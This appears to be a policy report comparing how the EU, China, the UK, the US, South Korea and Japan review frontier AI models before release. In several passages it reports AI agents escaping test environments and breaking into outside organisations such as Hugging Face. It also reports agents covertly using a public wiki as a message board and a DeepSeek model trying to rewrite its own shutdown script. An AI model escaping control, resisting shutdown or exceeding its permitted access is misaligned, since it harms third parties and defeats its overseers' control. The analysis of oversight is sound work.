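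The developer compares the result with the limits in its own framework, leaving a margin for error. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict the model, or keep it off the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists possible safeguards, including filtering the training data and giving users access in stages. Security measures include protecting unreleased weights from thieves and the company's own staff.

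This step is the closest the European system comes to a pass mark, but the company sets the mark and decides whether its model has reached it. The step still constrains the company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

The developer then writes a Model Report for the AI Office. It describes the model and its intended behavior, gives the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, includes any reports by outside evaluators, and explains why the developer decided to proceed. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report is due before the model goes on the market. The chapter allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must promptly send an interim report with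 its reasons for proceeding and any major change the model makes to the overall risks.

Suppose a developer launches a model in Europe on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer must settle its framework by 15 February. The Model Report is due by 1 March, but with the full delay it could arrive on 22 March. Officials would then see the test results three weeks after the public got the model, or its weights if the developer published them.

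After launch, the developer keeps monitoring for risks. It updates the report when something material changes, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights.

### What officials can do before a launch

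The AI Office does not have to approve the Model Report or reply to it, and the developer does not have to wait for an answer. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, urged AI companies in October to release their newest models only after they pass safety tests. Signatories have already promised to test, but she has no general power to hold a model back until she is satisfied.

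*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act's article on evaluations does not tie them to the launch date, so an early test is conceivable, at least if the company cooperates. But a developer that files its report on launch day gives officials little reason or time to test beforehand. Until then, they would have to rely on the notification, the framework and informal contacts.

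The deadlines also depend on when a model reaches the European market, so a company could use a model internally for months, or give it only to American partners, before its Model Report was due. The chapter requires some testing during development, but officials would not normally see the results until they received the report.

### Powers since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of scientists until then. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

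An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, so reports that the EU had delayed the AI Act are not true of the part on frontier models.

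| Power | Grounds | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | To check that a developer complies | Requests to more than 30 developers in August; requests to OpenAI and Anthropic reported in October |
| Test a model and demand access to it (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | No formal use announced |
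| Order repairs, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | To enforce the duties or deal with a serious risk | None announced |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | A breach of the rules, a false answer or a refusal of access | None announced |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Before the Commission orders a recall or another measure, it usually holds a formal dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission can then make those commitments binding. The dialogue protects developers from hasty decisions but makes a shutdown within hours unlikely.

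### First requests and a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that most of the requests went to firms not yet in informal contact with the office, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received any at that point.

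That changed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations in other tests that summer. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. One subject of the requests was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape from.

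On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The EU investigation described in earlier headlines was therefore not yet a formal case.

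Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had gone further in September, when he said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was describing what the law allows. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, but that access doesn't show that the Commission had used its power to demand it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to the earlier Mythos model, and the later access may have been voluntary too.

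The incidents also tested the duty to report. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. If they waited that long to tell the Commission, it would be hard to say they reported without undue delay. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

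### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

A case against either company would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption covers the incidents. Officials could answer that a company that lets a model escape during a test has failed to assess its risks properly, an argument that Bloomberg's sources mentioned.

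The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company planned these break-ins. The Act's introductory notes, which guide courts but do not bind them, say that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. The case for the exemption is also weaker for any model that European customers could already use at the time of the incident, because that model was no longer in testing before release.

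A ruling against the Commission would leave a serious gap. A developer would have to report on a model's dangers once Europeans could buy it, but might have no obligation to the AI Office over harm the same model did to a European organisation a month before that. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress has a similar gap, since it excludes incidents in structured testing.

### Staff and expertise

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. An Agence Europe headline says 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Either figure is small for a body that must read long technical reports, judge whether a company's tests were good enough and prepare cases that will hold up in court. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at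 least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists. According to the European Commission, the panel can warn of systemic risks and held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Several members, including Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, helped write the Code. That experience is useful, but it may make them slow to see the Code's faults when they advise on enforcement.

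### Who signed the Code

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list of signatories. Signatories gain some legal certainty because they can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under the Act but must show compliance another way.

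Meta rejected the Code because, according to its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, it created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). His complaint has some basis, since the Act does not mention a framework two weeks before launch or a fixed set of four risks. But guidance has to be more specific than the law it explains, and without such details a company can hardly be certain what "assess and mitigate" means.

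xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright chapters harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Its partial signature matters more for pre-release review than Meta's refusal of the whole Code, because the chapter xAI accepted contains the Model Report. No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have not made the same commitment. The AI Office would have to use its legal powers to get comparable information from them.

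### Late launches in Europe

Several AI products have reached Europe later than the United States, but the best-known delays arose from disputes over the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, rather than from the duty to document risks. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to the EU that July, after the Irish privacy regulator said it had not received the information it needed. Meta paused its plans for an AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to training on Facebook and Instagram posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025.

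In June 2024 Apple said that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open their systems to rivals, prevented it from offering its Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year. The features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after American ones. Apple was fighting the competition rules at the time and had an interest in showing Europeans the drawbacks of those rules, so its explanation for the delay is partly advocacy.

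In July 2024 Meta also said it would not release its upcoming open-weight multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios reported at the time that the problem was privacy law and training data rather than the AI Act. The licence for the models that followed excluded European companies and individuals.

Other cases have no clear legal cause. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but kept it from the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland until the end of February 2025. The AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom or Switzerland, so it cannot fully explain the delay.

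All these delays began before August 2025, when the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. They show that European regulation can slow a launch, but not that the Act has done so. Companies may have delayed some products in anticipation of the Act, but none gave that as the reason for these delays. OpenAI released GPT-5 in both Europe and the United States on 7 August 2025, five days after the rules took effect, but one launch during a year without enforcement is weak evidence that the Act doesn't delay releases. Europeans lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an American export control.

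Under the Code, a developer has little reason to delay a European launch merely because its Model Report is unfinished, since the developer can ask for the extra 15 business days. Delay is more likely if a company finds a risk it cannot accept or fears a fine for a weak assessment. A fair test of whether the rules delay launches would compare European and American release dates for systemic-risk models since August 2026. It would treat models separately from features such as memory or voice, which often raise their own privacy questions.

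## China's registration of AI services before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can keep an AI service offline until it is satisfied with the service's answers. Neither the European Commission nor any American agency has a comparable routine power. But the CAC mainly checks for political and other prohibited content, which is not what worries most Western advocates of review.

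### The rule and how officials apply it

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Article 17 requires anyone who offers the mainland public a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator. Bit Wise writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that this generally covers every chatbot or image generator open to the public, though the wording sounds narrow. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024.

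Article 17 does not require companies to file before launch. It refers to an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms (the software that chooses what people see online), which lets a company file up to 10 working days after it starts the service. But for generative AI, officials added a second, much harder filing, in which they test the model before launch. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and that formal law might follow. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement.

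Scholars have disagreed about whether the registration requirement is a form of licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' view that many companies now only had to register with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. They may partly be describing different companies, because a business that builds an application on someone else's filed model only has to register it locally. Sheehan's description better fits a company launching its own chatbot in China, which needs official acceptance before the launch.

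### A filing step by step

A company with a new chatbot usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. For the second filing, it gives the CAC's provincial office a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials are not satisfied with the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

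Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does this testing. Some said the provincial offices do it, others said these offices only forward the documents to the central CAC, and some said the CAC pays outside agencies to do it. Officials have not published the questions they use. Once officials accept a service, the CAC adds it to a central list, and applications that use the service must display the model's name and filing number.

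The company's own tests follow a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard first requires a company to check a random sample from each source of training data before collecting the data and another sample afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It must also filter everything it keeps.

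The company then writes its own banks of questions and tests the model on a random selection from each.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum number tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
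| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

Refusing to discuss politics would be the easiest way for a model to pass the other tests, but it would then fail the last one. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 test questions, and the bank must include questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". Developers therefore have to train it to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than blocking them. They must also update the question banks every month and a list of at least 10,000 keywords every week.

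A company that writes its own test can make it easy, so the officials' test accounts are an important check. CSET doubts that the state can enforce the stricter parts of the standard because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Filing times and the size of the register

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for a new model, and two to three months for an application built on a filed one. The officials were promoting their own achievement, and their offices have had plenty of practice because Beijing has more filed models than any other part of the country. A company elsewhere would be wise to plan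 for the longer estimate. Bit Wise also thought some companies might spend a long time repeating the cycle of tests and corrections, which an average would not show.

China's register of generative AI services had 302 services at the end of 2024, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 applications that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Officials accepted 133 services in September and October 2026, or more than two a day. Even with the work divided among the provinces, that pace probably leaves little time to investigate each service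 in depth.

The register lists only successful filings, so it can't be used to tell how many companies gave up. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them. A company also can't formally fail, because it can always change the model and try again.

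Many products reach the public without any filing. By July 2026 a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The register, including applications, had fewer than 2,000 entries at the end of August, so most of those products cannot have been on it, though some may not have had to file.

### What officials look for

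The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight concern politics and public order, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover business misconduct such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company must write at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. CSET (2025) concludes that China's standards for generative AI reflect its leaders' worry about output the Communist Party finds objectionable.

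None of the 31 risks in the standard is about a model's ability to hack computers, help make biological weapons or escape human control. A question about making a pathogen could count under terrorism or danger to health, and officials may well ask such questions. But the standard measures how often a model's answers are acceptable, and a pass mark of 90 per cent suits offensive text much better than weapons, because a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. The standard also has no equivalent of the British cyber ranges. Its security checks, such as searches for hidden backdoors, protect the model and its users.

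As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the CAC has added these dangers to the filing. Chinese officials do take them seriously outside the filing. The government's safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 discuss loss of control, and officials are writing rules for AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The state is also developing a safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions only data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).

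The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. The first of six major AI risks he listed was the threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). That ranking helps explain why the filing still concentrates on content.

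China may pass a broader AI law. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the drafting of a model law that proposes licences for high-risk AI activities.

### DeepSeek's own tests

For now, the clearest Chinese example of testing for these dangers before release comes from a company, DeepSeek, which published a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that for each danger, DeepSeek will compare every new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models that other companies offer only as a service.

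If a new model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish its weights after ordinary safety tests. If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but is behind the overall leaders, it needs further analysis, safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee. A model that matches the leaders also needs the committee's approval, and DeepSeek may publish it only if tests put it comfortably below the company's limits.

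DeepSeek will test every downloadable model without the filters it uses on its own service, because those filters do not come with the weights. About a week before this policy came out, the research group Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without such filters and 12 per cent with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

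The design is sensible, but DeepSeek judges its models against limits it sets itself, as developers do under the European Code. The committee draws its members from the company's management and teams, and invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them.

### What escapes the filing

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore use a powerful new model internally indefinitely without filing anything. The exemption is less clear for products sold to other businesses, since Bit Wise heard that officials sometimes applied the rules to these.

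The rule also doesn't cover services abroad, so a company can launch overseas while it waits for acceptance at home. The Measures regulate services and don't mention publishing a model's weights. A company that uses downloaded weights to run a public chatbot has to file if it does so in China, but not if it does so in Brazil. The American framework also exempts open-weight models, so a Chinese developer can publish a model worldwide without having to let either government test the model's hacking skills.

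The CAC has started to cover some models that run outside a company's data centres. In July and August 2026 it accepted seven services that run on mobile phones, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and it accepted three more in the following two months. The standard requires such services to check their output on the device, keep logs and receive updates. These requirements work only because the provider still controls the software, which it does not when users download a model's weights.

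### Speed under mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review can point out that Chinese companies must register their AI services before launch and still release new products quickly. They completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The register includes DeepSeek, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and regulation has clearly not crushed that company. China's example is good evidence against the claim that any approval requirement will stop an industry.

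China's registration process is weak evidence that the reviews proposed in the West would be quick. It involves asking a chatbot a few thousand questions, which takes less skill and equipment than testing whether a model can take over a computer network. While waiting for acceptance, a Chinese developer can also keep training, use the model internally, publish the weights and sell the service abroad. A rule that stopped all of these until officials had finished would set the developer back far more.

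Chinese developers also have some protection at home. Article 20 lets the state block foreign services that break the rules, so companies in the Chinese market compete mainly with others that face the same review. An American company under a similar rule would lack this protection in most of its foreign markets. The remaining gap between American and Chinese models has too many possible causes for the filing system to explain much of it.

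### From vetting to control of speech

Opponents of review draw a different lesson from China. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argues that a light registration duty there turned into a veto over what AI products may say. Loesel wrote it for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, when the White House was considering its first draft order. In his view, a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

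This history is half right. The CAC did turn a notice that companies could file after launch into an approval they needed before it, apparently without any change in the wording of the law. This should worry anyone who relies on a scheme's text to keep it voluntary or light.

But Chinese officials were concerned with public opinion from the start. The 2022 registry singled out algorithms that could influence it, and the first content rule in the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The government was extending an existing system of censorship to a new technology. China's example is therefore not evidence of how likely a review limited to hacking or biological weapons is to turn political. Loesel also leaves out the First Amendment, which would make a demand for particular political answers hard to defend if a company was willing to sue.

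Loesel's concern about later administrations is still reasonable. Trump's January 2025 order already called for AI systems free from "ideological bias", and officials could try to make that a condition of release. Loesel would instead keep testing voluntary, through CAISI. That would deny officials a formal veto, but five weeks after he wrote, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline without any licensing law.

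## How the schemes compare

Only China's government routinely keeps an AI product offline after it does badly in pre-launch tests, and those tests barely cover hacking or weapons. The British and American institutes test for those dangers but cannot stop a launch. South Korea and Japan have passed AI laws, but neither law lets officials delay a model's release for testing.

| Scheme | Legal force | Trigger | What is tested | Time before launch | Consequence of a bad result | Open-weight models | What is published |
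|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | Developer's agreement | Hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomy, safeguards | Not fixed | Advice | Tests some, mostly after release | Selected results and methods |
| CAISI (US) | None | Developer's agreement | Hacking, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Not fixed | Advice | Tests some Chinese ones after release | Mainly reports on Chinese models |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | None for developers | Secret score on a hacking test | Hacking | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None in the order | Reportedly exempt | The order, but not the test or the framework |
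| EU AI Act and Code | Binding Act, optional Code | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Developer tests for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Report due by launch, or up to 15 business days later | Developer must reduce the risk; Commission can fine, restrict or recall | Covered if they carry systemic risk | The rules, but not the full reports |
| China | Binding in practice | A service open to the mainland public | Political and other prohibited content | Two to six months in practice | Service stays offline until officials accept it | Publishing weights is not covered | The standard and a list of accepted services |
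| South Korea | Binding, with small fines | At least 10²⁶ operations | Developer assesses its own risks | None set | Order to correct a breach | No general exemption | The law and decree |
| Japan | No penalties | None | No required test | None set | Guidance | No separate rule | Testing guides |

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to send the results to the science ministry. The accompanying decree sets a minimum of 10²⁶ operations for these systems, the same figure as in Biden's order. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country to deal with the ministry.

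The Act does not tie the report to a launch date, and the ministry does not have to approve it. If a developer neglects these duties, the minister can order it to comply, and the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover more than ten thousand times as much. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a big developer's main reason to comply in Korea is to stay on good terms with the ministry.

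Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance, but the Act sets no penalties or threshold and doesn't require developers to submit models for review. Developers are therefore about as free to release a model in Japan as in the UK. Japan's AI safety institute, founded in February 2024, publishes guides on evaluation and red-teaming.

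### Counting computation or measuring ability

The European and Korean thresholds are based on the computation used in training, while the American threshold is based on how well a model can hack. The law firm Cooley points out in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) that the American benchmark is classified, whereas the EU's criteria are public. A company can work out from its training plans whether it will have to report to the EU. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the American secrecy helps turn a voluntary scheme into a mandatory one, because a company has to engage with the government just to find out whether its model meets the benchmark.

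A computing threshold becomes less accurate over time, however. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. That model would be as dangerous as one that Korea covers now, but it would be far below the Korean threshold and just above the European one. If ordinary models meanwhile grow past the threshold, the rule also covers systems that nobody is worried about.

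A test of ability avoids both errors only for the ability it measures. A model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking would fall outside the American designation, but the EU would cover it if its training was large enough. The EU can also correct the results of its threshold in both directions, since companies can contest them and the Commission can designate smaller models. This combination seems better than either measure alone because it gives developers early notice and still lets officials respond to what a model can do.

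### Testers without power and regulators without tests

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models through pre-deployment tests, but that the institute would need legislation to compel access. The European Commission, by contrast, has strong legal powers but has announced no tests of its own.

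Britain has testing skills that the EU lacks, but not the EU's legal powers. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it could bring in skills that its small evaluation unit does not have. Appointing another government's institute would be politically awkward, but the Commission could hire people who use the same methods. Britain is spending more on testing without adding legal power. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announces another £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no separate figure for testing.

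The United States is adding private auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, have each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place for their safety controls, so an auditor hired on time may have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check. Unlike a European Model Report, these audits are not tied to any launch.

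China has tests and the power to act on the results, but outsiders can learn only that a chatbot passed, not how well. No government in the table combines expert tests for the most serious dangers, the power to stop a launch, and regular publication of the results.

### Security and content

CAISI tests whether a model can break into a network, and a Chinese filing provides almost no evidence of that. CAISI's tests, in turn, don't show whether the model would satisfy Chinese censors. Chinese officials can work quickly because they mainly read answers to questions, whereas a cyber range takes specialists to build and a lot of computing power to run.

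European rules fall partly between security testing and review of political speech. They cover weapons and hacking, but also harmful manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, where judgement depends more on values. A model that can take over a simulated network in London can also do it in Seoul, so a government could reasonably use another's security tests. It would have little use for another's rulings on acceptable political speech.

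The United States and China both produce leading models, but neither requires a security review before a developer publishes a model's weights, and reportedly neither even invites one. The lack of review matters more as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. An ability that officials guard carefully in a closed model may therefore be available for download within about half a year. The EU does cover open-weight models, but its power to recall a model has little effect once the weights are public.

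### Whether allies can test American models

Most of the strongest closed models are American, so other governments can review them only if the developers and, in practice, US officials allow it. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 does not mention foreign governments. If an allied institute counts as a trusted partner, it has to wait until the American review ends. For example, a developer that gave the US government a model for 30 days from 1 March could share it with British testers on 31 March. If the developer then released the model publicly on 14 April, the British testers would have had two weeks with it before release.

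The framework may settle whether foreign governments would qualify, but it is unpublished. When Axios asked in August, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond.

The September request to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them is better documented. Politico reported on 24 September that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official explained that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

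If that claim means that the British could not test models before release, it is hard to reconcile with earlier launches. UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to the institute in September. The official may have meant only that US agencies go first, which would fit both cases if they had already seen the models.

The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. This is a reasonable argument for delaying access for foreign companies, but a weaker one for delaying a testing institute, whose job is to find dangers and warn people. Britain runs much of the same software as the United States, so a flaw that threatens an American hospital may also threaten a British one. US officials could have made a better argument by citing UK AISI's accident in July, when agents being tested attacked outsiders. Each additional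 organisation that holds an unreleased model is also another target for thieves.

The administration then reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap may have been closer to six weeks for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September to a group of American organisations only.

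As far as is publicly known in early December 2026, American developers can therefore share unreleased models with Britain because officials currently tolerate it. No published rule would stop those officials from changing their minds again. Other allies have even less assurance. The Center for European Policy Analysis notes in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* that UK AISI was the only non-American body given Mythos Preview to judge its safety. The EU's agency ENISA got later models, but only after they had reached partners or the public.

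### Foreign users in June 2026

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June had already shown allied countries how little say they had. The Commerce Department's letter, as reported, applied equally to British government testers and Chinese programmers. Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 because of a fault they had not caused and could not assess, though in practice Americans lost access too.

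Organisations abroad that depended on Mythos 5 for defensive work were in a harder position, because Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners when the controls ended. UK AISI had access to the model again by late July. A foreign bank waiting for clearance got no hearing and had no published criteria to meet.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes standards for access to frontier models as fragmented and ad hoc, and treats the June directive as direct evidence of America's control over its laboratories. Reddy, writing from an Indian perspective, says the controls strengthen the debate over AI sovereignty, or how far a country can depend on AI it does not control. Neither point requires bad intent from Washington. A review designed to protect American systems has no obvious way to account for losses to people elsewhere unless their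 governments take part.

### What the network of institutes has tested

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up organisations like UK AISI. An international network of such institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, British, American and Singaporean testers tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its ability in several languages. They found that small differences in method can change the results. In a second exercise in early 2025, the network tested two other open-weight models in ten languages. In a third, in July 2025, it tried out ways to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

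These exercises examined models that were already available and mainly produced better methods. No government learned from them whether a new model was safe to release. Britain and the United States, by contrast, have jointly tested unreleased models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 and Kimi K3 before its weights came out in July 2026.

UK AISI has been building other partnerships. In May 2026 it agreed with its Australian counterpart to work on good evaluation practice and share findings, AISI announced. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, also named France, Germany and Canada as partners and promised a guide to best practice for the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Many of these countries wanted to learn from the British test of Mythos Preview, a model they could not examine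 themselves. This informal use of British findings is the closest that one government's review has come so far to serving other governments.

### What it would take to accept another government's test

None of the schemes in the table accepts another government's test as a substitute for its own requirements. The Model Report that a developer sends to the EU's AI Office has to contain any reports by outside evaluators, so a developer could include a British or American report in it. The AI Office would not have to agree with that report.

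To use another government's test results, a government needs to know which version of the model the testers had, whether the safeguards were on, what tools they gave it, how many tokens it could process and how often they repeated each task. Two institutes could report different scores for the same model just because one stopped each attempt at 50 million tokens and the other at 100 million. Shared software makes results easier to compare, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing tool.

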